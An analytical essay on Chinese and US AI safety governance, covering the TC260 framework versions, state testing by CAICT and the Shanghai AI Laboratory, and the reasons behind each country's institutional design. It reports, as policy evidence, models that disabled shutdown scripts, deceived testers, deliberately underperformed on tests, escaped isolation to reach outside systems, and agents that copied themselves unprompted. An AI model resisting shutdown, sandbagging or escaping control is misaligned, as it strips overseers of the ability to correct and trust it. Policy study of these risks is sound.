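| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
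| 2.0 (2025) | AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence first; adds "preventing loss of control" as a principle | Terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI; developers should keep it out of training data |
| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have already resisted shutdown and deceived their testers | Attackers could build and spread autonomous cyber weapons |

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces how the first two versions treated loss of control. It also describes an expert commentary on the CAC's website, which explained the new principle in version 2.0 as a guard against risks to human survival and referred to AI "breaking loose".

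In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) report that in version 2.0, TC260 called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. These controls would help only if the system could not disable them. Sheehan and Singer found the remedy for the misuse of open-source models unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

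TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) deals much more with what AI systems already do. Its preface describes AI as beginning to accelerate its own improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that improvement will escape human control. The model risks it lists include taking system permissions without authorization, hiding abilities and refusing users' commands.

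A box in the text cites industry reports of models that edited or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that recognized a test and deliberately did worse on it. TC260 also mentions models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and got into real outside systems, probably a reference to the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. A second box covers autonomous cyberattacks. Western evaluators worry about these same behaviors, and this document, drafted under the CAC's guidance, describes them in similar terms.

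The same document mixes these risks with other national concerns, so quoting only the boxes would be misleading. TC260 lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a supply-chain risk, without naming the United States. It also calls promoting innovation the first priority of AI governance, and preventing risk its starting point and goal.

### Does the framework bind anyone?

No version of the framework is legally binding. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) calls version 1.0 non-binding guidance, and Sheehan and Singer say the same of version 2.0. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says that version 3.0 isn't mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when overseeing companies.

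However, China's guidance can become enforceable faster than its American equivalent. Within four months of publishing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were in effect. Labeling deals with a problem that censors already cared about, so standards on loss of control may not move as quickly.

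Version 2.0 introduced five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. TC260 soon invited organizations to help draft a formal grading standard. Regulators don't appear to have attached duties to the highest level. Doing so would give China something close to a legal threshold for frontier risk.

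TC260's more practical documents have said less about extreme risks. Its September 2025 guide to AI emergencies covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. The guide sorts incidents into four severity levels and sets out when companies should notify regulators, but Concordia AI found no mention of loss of control in it. A later 90-page report on AI agents identifies 11 threats, most of them near-term problems such as data leaks. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI sees some concern about loss of control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene.

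The CAC itself went a little further in May 2026, when it and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, a phrase that could refer to an agent deleting the wrong files or to one evading its operators.

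The framework is aimed mainly at readers inside China. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, which would have been the natural place for a diplomatic document. Version 3.0 appeared at the same event a year later. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on Xinhua's website, lists one of the CAC's technical centers among the drafters. The framework is therefore better evidence of the problems Chinese regulators expect to face than CnAISDA's Paris initiative is.

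### Zhou Bowen's standards group

On March 20, 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. A group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies had previously done most of this work. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists four vice-chairs, from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a police ministry research institute, and a national center that evaluates information technology security.

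These five leaders have more power than CnAISDA's to change what Chinese companies do. Two come from CnAISDA member institutions, and the other three work for bodies close to the police and cybersecurity authorities. They also produce formal TC260 standards, which can become part of how regulators judge a company.

At the group's first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognize each other's test results. The priorities TC260 published four days later were more ordinary: AI application grading, companies' safety maturity, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. Agents and guardrails bear on frontier risk, but TC260 did not list weapons or loss of control separately. Zhou's speech is evidence that the chair takes frontier risk seriously, but the list is better evidence of what the group would work on first.

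### What CAICT has tested

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs the most regular of the state-backed tests. It launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the national industry alliance to recruit companies. The companies register, CAICT tests their products, and those that pass receive certificates.

In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models from tests that focused on writing code. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It answers to the ministry responsible for promoting the industry, yet it rated 11 of the 15 models as medium risk or higher.

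Other CAICT tests show how closely the Chinese idea of safety is tied to content. CAICT worked with the financial technology company Ant Group to examine the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. CAICT found sensitive categories of material in 6 percent of cases and called this a new type of content security risk. It also reported that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which it did not name, rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it.

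ChinAI notes that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it keeps customers from avoiding the worst products. A high-risk rating has no automatic legal consequence, and no Chinese regulator appears to have suspended a model because of one.

In February 2026, CAICT broadened its benchmark to cover deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. This reversed the trend of 2025, when its published results had narrowed to coding and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and the first results concerned agents on phones and other devices. Those agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would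 test for the new frontier risks and publish the results.

### What the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for loss of control more directly. In a 2025 study, its researchers asked whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. They built two situations that might prompt an agent to do so. In one, a surge in demand threatened to overload the system the agent was managing. In the other, the agent's own computing resources were cut.

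The researchers divided self-replication into four steps, so that they could see how far each agent got:

1. It recognizes that its situation calls for action.
2. It forms an intention to copy itself.
3. It makes a working copy.
4. It checks that the copy has solved the problem.

According to Concordia AI, more than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency toward what the researchers called uncontrolled self-replication. An operator who doesn't know how many copies of an agent are running has already lost some control, whatever the reason for the copying. The finding isn't evidence of an intent to escape, since an agent may copy itself to handle more customers, and it doesn't prove that a model could get past a company's security.

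The laboratory had also published a wider assessment in July 2025, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, automated AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. It set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or automated research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, has therefore published thresholds of the kind CnAISDA proposed in Paris.

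Neither study appears to have led a regulator to act. The laboratory is well equipped for such work because it trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, a widely used collection of hundreds of benchmarks. Yet Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether a product is approved. He also points out that the laboratory's own models compete with those it might evaluate. Zhou both directs the laboratory and heads WG9, which makes that conflict more important but also gives the standards group a leader who understands the tests.

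### The warnings of 2026

Senior officials began to speak more openly about loss of control in the summer of 2026. In June, a month before Xi's speech in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang warned at a conference in Dalian that humanity risked "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

According to Concordia AI's September 10 report, the CAC later flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI combined with biology. A warning from the CAC is more informative than one from CnAISDA, because the CAC could add these risks to the tests that companies must pass.

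Three days later a CAC magazine published the article in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. Chen wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. According to China Daily, he also warned that hostile forces use AI to spread political rumors, which he called a direct threat to "China's political, institutional and ideological security". The system he wants could be a defense against foreign hackers, an instrument of censorship or a check on dangerous Chinese models, and his article supports the first two readings better than the third.

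Version 3.0 of the framework came out the day after Chen's article. The timing suggests some coordination, since all three September statements came from the CAC, its magazine or a committee under its guidance. This makes them weaker evidence of agreement across the government than three independent warnings would be.

The foreign ministry took a different tone the same month. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development, the ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). But when Xi visited Washington later in September, he insisted that AI must stay under human control. These positions are compatible if Chinese leaders think they can keep control without slowing down. They also had reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the leading American company, since it might preserve that company's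 lead.

### Is there a national evaluator?

China does not appear to have created a national body with the legal power to test frontier models for severe risks. Triolo describes a distributed network in which the Shanghai laboratory builds tests, researchers in Beijing define the risks, and TC260 and CAICT write standards. He argues that the Chinese government usually governs strategic technologies this way and that foreigners were wrong to look for a single institute. He may be right, but someone in the network still needs the power to obtain an unreleased model and stop its release, and no one appears to have that power for frontier risks.

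Officials have acknowledged part of the gap. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical center. Wang said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. A colleague from another body that helped draft the framework described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could work without a national institute if the spot checks covered unreleased models and a bad result delayed the launch.

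Legal scholars have proposed further measures. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want developers of foundation models to monitor for and prevent catastrophic crises, including those caused by loss of control. Two scholars at Tongji University have proposed a permanent center to assess the risks of open-source models, because they think China lacks adequate ways to do so. Neither proposal has become law. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

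The CAC may not need a new law to start requiring tests for frontier risks. Almost every public chatbot already goes through a CAC procedure, and TC260 could add questions about biological weapons, or tests of whether agents resist shutdown, to the standard that testers use. This would miss models that a company uses only internally or releases only as weights, but it would give China a compulsory test for some frontier risks, which the United States doesn't have.

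### Is the state more committed than its institute?

The Chinese state looks more committed to reducing frontier risk than CnAISDA does. State laboratories run tests that CnAISDA doesn't, the country's main regulator has named loss of control as a danger, and its standards committee has described the problem in more detail each year. This is good evidence that some influential officials believe the risk is real, and that China is increasingly able to assess it.

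China's testing and regulation is much weaker evidence that its government puts safety ahead of other aims. The CAC has real power over chatbots, but a government unconcerned about catastrophe would also want that power, to control political speech. The CAC's compulsory test also doesn't separately cover the severe risks in question. None of the Chinese tests of frontier risk is known to have delayed a model, whereas American officials held back two companies' models in June 2026, using powers held outside the US institute.

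This fits what Alvin Graylin heard in private conversations at the World AI Conference in July 2026, which was that regulators put control of content first and paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Graylin thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far with them. The CAC's warning and version 3.0 both came two months later, so priorities may have begun to change. But the test that Chinese companies must pass before they open a chatbot to the public still fits Graylin's description better than it fits the September warnings.

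## Which explanations of the two designs fit the evidence?

An institute with little money or power could belong to a government that doesn't fear frontier AI, to one that fears it but hasn't decided what to do, or to one whose experts and decision-makers sit in different agencies. Analysts have argued for each of these. Nearly all the explanations fit most of the facts, so the most useful facts are those that one explanation predicts and another doesn't.

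### Did China's leaders mainly want a seat abroad?

Singer and colleagues think the experts who built CnAISDA sincerely fear catastrophe. But they think the leaders who backed it probably did so mainly to take part in global discussions, since the leaders' immediate priority was to use AI for economic growth. They call CnAISDA a "passport" to those discussions. Before the launch, DigiChina had interpreted it similarly, as an attempt by China to be included in those discussions after being left out of the institutes' network.

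Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment researcher, gives some testimony about the motive in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He reports that in 2024 foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for the network's first meeting. Some Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to found one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. Sheehan doesn't name his sources. He also heard that CnAISDA comes under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which makes the earlier guesses about its backer more likely to be right.

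If leaders mainly wanted CnAISDA to represent China abroad, it would probably have remained a body for meeting foreigners. If they wanted it to reduce the risks from Chinese models, they would probably have given it domestic work. In AI Frontiers, Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote that a larger domestic role would be stronger evidence of leaders' concern. By July 2026 CnAISDA had added research and standards to its stated aims, but it still wasn't known to have tested a model. This fits the first explanation of CnAISDA's purpose, but it doesn't show that leaders were unconcerned about domestic risks, because they could have left that work to the CAC and its standards committee.

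The same authors had proposed judging CnAISDA's influence at home by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed. The premier attended, but the revised company commitments left "frontier" risks undefined and DeepSeek didn't sign them. This outcome gives little support to hopes that CnAISDA would soon change Chinese policy.

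A wish for a seat doesn't explain all the official interest. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes a June 2024 report in which CAICT called AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's worries about an AI takeover to explain why AI models need testing. So someone in an official body was arguing for tests because of catastrophic risk eight months before the Paris launch.

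### Bad faith or promising signs?

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, is much more pessimistic. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, mainly because Chinese leaders fear falling further behind the United States more than they fear terrorists with a dangerous model. China is only about eight months behind and believes it can catch up, so it treats safety talks as a way to get technology.

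As evidence, McGuire cites the 2024 government talks in Geneva, where he says the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that China has long refused substantive arms control. Chinese military strategists believe that concessions to Washington helped weaken the Soviet Union, and no Chinese leader has lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He expects Beijing to accept real limits only if a disaster frightens it or the American lead grows so large that Beijing fears American AI.

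The evidence from Geneva is weaker than McGuire makes it sound. Sheehan, citing the official readout, says the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which also included the CAC, the NDRC, and the science and industry ministries. The Asia Society says that diplomatic and security generalists, not technical institutions, staffed the channel. McGuire was in a good position to know what the Chinese side said, but the makeup of its delegation doesn't show that it came only to complain.

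MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Chinese officials' words, citing statements going back to 2017 as evidence that China wants to coordinate. In 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Xi's 2026 warning about loss of control is the latest example.

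Officials of different ranks have repeated this message for years, which makes it stronger evidence than a single speech. But almost all of MIRI's evidence is what officials have said. The main exceptions are the Bletchley Declaration, Xi's agreement with Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and the founding of CnAISDA, which MIRI dates four months too late. None of these required China to slow or restrict a commercial model. McGuire calls the nuclear agreement sensible but thinks the two countries probably could not agree on any other military use of AI.

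MIRI's reading implies that the Chinese government would at least be curious about a proposal for mutual restraint, while McGuire's implies that it would refuse. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. This favors McGuire's reading, although an offer from the US government would have been a fairer test than one from an American company.

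McGuire's reading also predicts that Chinese participants will put access to technology first. In Graylin and colleagues, Alvin Graylin reports that the most frequent request at the July 2026 conference was for the United States to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. But several people told him, unprompted, that they would support an international safety evaluation standard modeled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. Graylin agrees with skeptics about Beijing's motive but not about what follows from it, because an arrangement that requires little of China could still give outsiders something new to verify.

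Documents written for readers in China fit McGuire's reading less well. If safety talk were mainly a way to get American chips, TC260 would have had little reason to tell Chinese companies about models that resist shutdown. Catching up doesn't always come first, either. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who also worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, points out that Chinese regulators, fearing that they would give Washington leverage, have stopped AI companies from buying Nvidia chips the companies want. Beijing will therefore hold back its own developers for security against the United States, but it has not visibly done so to reduce frontier risk.

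McGuire's argument about negotiations is a good reason to expect little from CnAISDA's diplomacy. Even if he is right, it is a weaker reason to conclude that Chinese leaders don't fear the technology, because a government that refuses every treaty may still test its own models carefully.

### Xue Lan's account, and a government that hasn't decided

Chinese experts connected to CnAISDA describe China's approach more favorably. In a *People's Daily* interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue Lan called loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk and said it had already begun to emerge. He wanted humans to keep ultimate control and to avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without engineers. He argued that China leads through action, that political will comes first, and that China quickly passes rules when a problem appears. He saw little reason to expect more from the United States.

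Xue advises the State Council and was speaking to the party's newspaper, so he was unlikely to criticize the government. In the translated interview, he defended the new World AI Cooperation Organization at some length but never mentioned CnAISDA, which he had helped to launch.

Xue's claim that China makes rules quickly is partly true. In April 2026, Chinese regulators finalized rules on chatbots that imitate people, prompted by worries about addiction and harm to children. But China has not acted as quickly on loss of control, the risk Xue considers most concerning, and companies still face no binding test for it.

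Gewirtz and Sheehan offer a better explanation of this order of priorities. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Beijing hadn't made up its mind about AI safety. When he asked people involved in version 2.0 of TC260's framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant, they said the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it.

Sheehan compares China's treatment of AI with its earlier treatment of the internet. The party first controlled what the internet let people say, then used it to develop the economy, and only later dealt with its wider social effects. For AI, the first stage lasted from 2021 to 2023, and the government is now promoting AI across the economy while it begins to regulate social harms. Gewirtz expects policy to turn harsher eventually, as it did for China's internet companies.

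This account predicts that guidance on frontier risk will grow more detailed while binding rules cover other subjects. McGuire's account gives no reason to expect the guidance, and Xue's predicts binding rules on frontier risk as well. Version 3.0 of the framework, published four months after Sheehan spoke, fits the prediction well. The account is still hard to disprove, because almost any mixture of alarming words and little action can look like indecision. It also becomes less convincing with time, since a government that describes a danger for several years without imposing any requirements has in effect decided not to regulate it.

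Sheehan adds a practical reason why Chinese companies do so little voluntary testing for frontier risks. They already have heavy compliance duties, while American developers historically had few and put more effort into voluntary tests. If he is right, the CAC's demanding content tests may be crowding out the tests most relevant to catastrophic risks.

### Why did the US institute survive?

Brad Carson welcomed the renaming as continuity, which he credited to support from lawmakers in both parties, industry and the public, according to MacKenzie. Carvao saw a turn toward innovation and competitiveness, which suggests instead that the office survived because it became useful to American industry and to the rivalry with China.

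Another possible explanation is that the serious work on risk moved to the security agencies. The Asia Society comes close to saying this about cyber risk. It describes the June 2026 executive order as a step toward treating some models less like commercial software and more like strategic technologies, with national security agencies leading the classified tests.

| Explanation | What it predicts and the others don't | What happened |
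|---|---|---|
| Both parties value the institute | Congress protects it with a law or more money | A House committee approved a bill unanimously, but Congress has passed no law and no increase |
| It serves industry and competition with China | It criticizes Chinese models in public and leaves American ones alone | Every separate model assessment published since December 2024 has been of Chinese models |
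| Risk work moved to security agencies | Intelligence officials, not the Commerce Department, decide which models need special review | The NSA's director decides, but only on cyber capabilities |

Bipartisan support existed early enough to have saved the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported it a month before Trump took office. But the unanimous committee vote in June 2026 is weaker evidence of bipartisan support than it looks, because the committee also unanimously approved most of the other bills it considered that day, including one on computing resources for researchers, according to Roll Call. In September, some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

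Bipartisan support may have made the institute harder to abolish, but it hasn't been strong enough to expand the institute. This support also doesn't show what supporters want from the institute. Carson praised both American leadership in AI and the monitoring of risks in a statement, and a legislator could vote for the institute while caring about only one of them.

Carvao's explanation is the best of the three at predicting what the institute publishes, but it is much worse at predicting what the administration did in 2026. Singer and colleagues recall that Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Gewirtz thinks Anthropic's Mythos changed the administration's mind by showing that dangerous capabilities already existed. The timing supports him, because the new testing agreements came the month after Anthropic announced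 Mythos, and the restrictions on American models came the month after that. An administration that cared only about industry and beating China would have had little reason to hold back leading American products.

The White House asked for more money for the institute before officials could have taken the news about Mythos into account. IFP lists rapid testing of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese models among the purposes of the increase, so the request fits either concern about risk or competition with China.

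The security-agency explanation is right about authority but overstates how much work has moved. The Energy Department's nuclear tests began before the institute's first testing agreement, so they never moved from the institute. The institute also kept some of its risk work. FedScoop reports that DualChem, the institute's chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models. If security agencies had taken over all the serious work, a test related to chemical weapons would have been an obvious candidate.

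This explanation is also the hardest to check, because classified work leaves few public traces.

### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society offers one explanation for both countries, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". It argues that governing frontier AI takes technical evaluation, national security review, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval, and that no agency in either country combines them. The bodies that know most about testing models usually can't give orders, and the agencies with that authority lack the specialized skill to test.

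If the main problem is that no agency can both identify a dangerous model and stop it, weak institutes reflect fragmented government more than insincerity on the part of a president or party leader. The Asia Society uses this fragmentation to explain why little may happen even when leaders want to act, but it still regards mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental.

The gap between the officials who act and those who understand the models would lead a frightened government to act clumsily, whereas an unconcerned government would not act at all. The export controls on Fable, which cut off Americans along with foreigners, look like clumsy action. In another example, from IFP, the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, although Mythos was the kind of model it needed to understand.

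In China, the gap helps explain why no regulator responded when the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported signs of uncontrolled self-replication. The lack of response is weaker evidence for the gap, though, because regulators who didn't care about self-replication would also have ignored the finding. The Asia Society adds that Chinese testing bodies don't appear to have built ties with cyber and biosecurity experts, or with police channels, that would let them test models under classified conditions.

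The claim that agencies with authority can't test AI is too strong in both countries. The NSA has considerable AI expertise, as the Asia Society acknowledges, and the Energy Department has tested for nuclear risks. The CAC is an even clearer exception because it makes companies test chatbots before release. Sheehan says it has begun to look beyond political content to cyberattacks, psychological harm and agents. It may lack the skill to test for biological weapons or resistance to shutdown, but it already has the authority, a testing procedure and a standards group led by the head of the Shanghai laboratory. China therefore seems to lack a decision to test for these risks more than it lacks an agency to oversee the tests.

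### What fragmentation leaves unexplained

Governments often divide authority on purpose. The Asia Society itself calls China's system "fragmented by design" and says Xi has balanced responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of giving it to a single chain of command. If so, fragmentation may hinder Xi, but it exists partly because he has put something else, perhaps control over rivals within the party, ahead of a stronger regulator.

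According to Sheehan, China's leadership gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared, though it never announced this and outsiders can't tell how well it works. The NDRC has since led the national plan to spread AI through the economy. If a lack of coordination were the whole problem, we would expect the NDRC, which Sheehan heard also oversees CnAISDA, to have made some comparable effort on frontier risk.

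The Asia Society's comparison with nuclear power is a fair reason for patience, since governments often take years to build institutions for a new technology. But Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, the year after Hiroshima. The US and Chinese governments have also acted quickly on AI when they wanted to. China had rules for generative AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, and the United States took Fable off the market within days of its launch.

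Fragmentation is least convincing as an explanation for choices that one official could make alone. Lutnick could have mentioned loss of control in the mandate he wrote for the US institute without another agency's expertise. Fragmentation also doesn't explain why the White House removed the institute's new director after four days, or why the institute's assessments of Chinese models appeared in July 2026 but any assessments of American models did not. CnAISDA's founders could have published a Chinese version of its website at the launch without settling which ministry should regulate frontier models.
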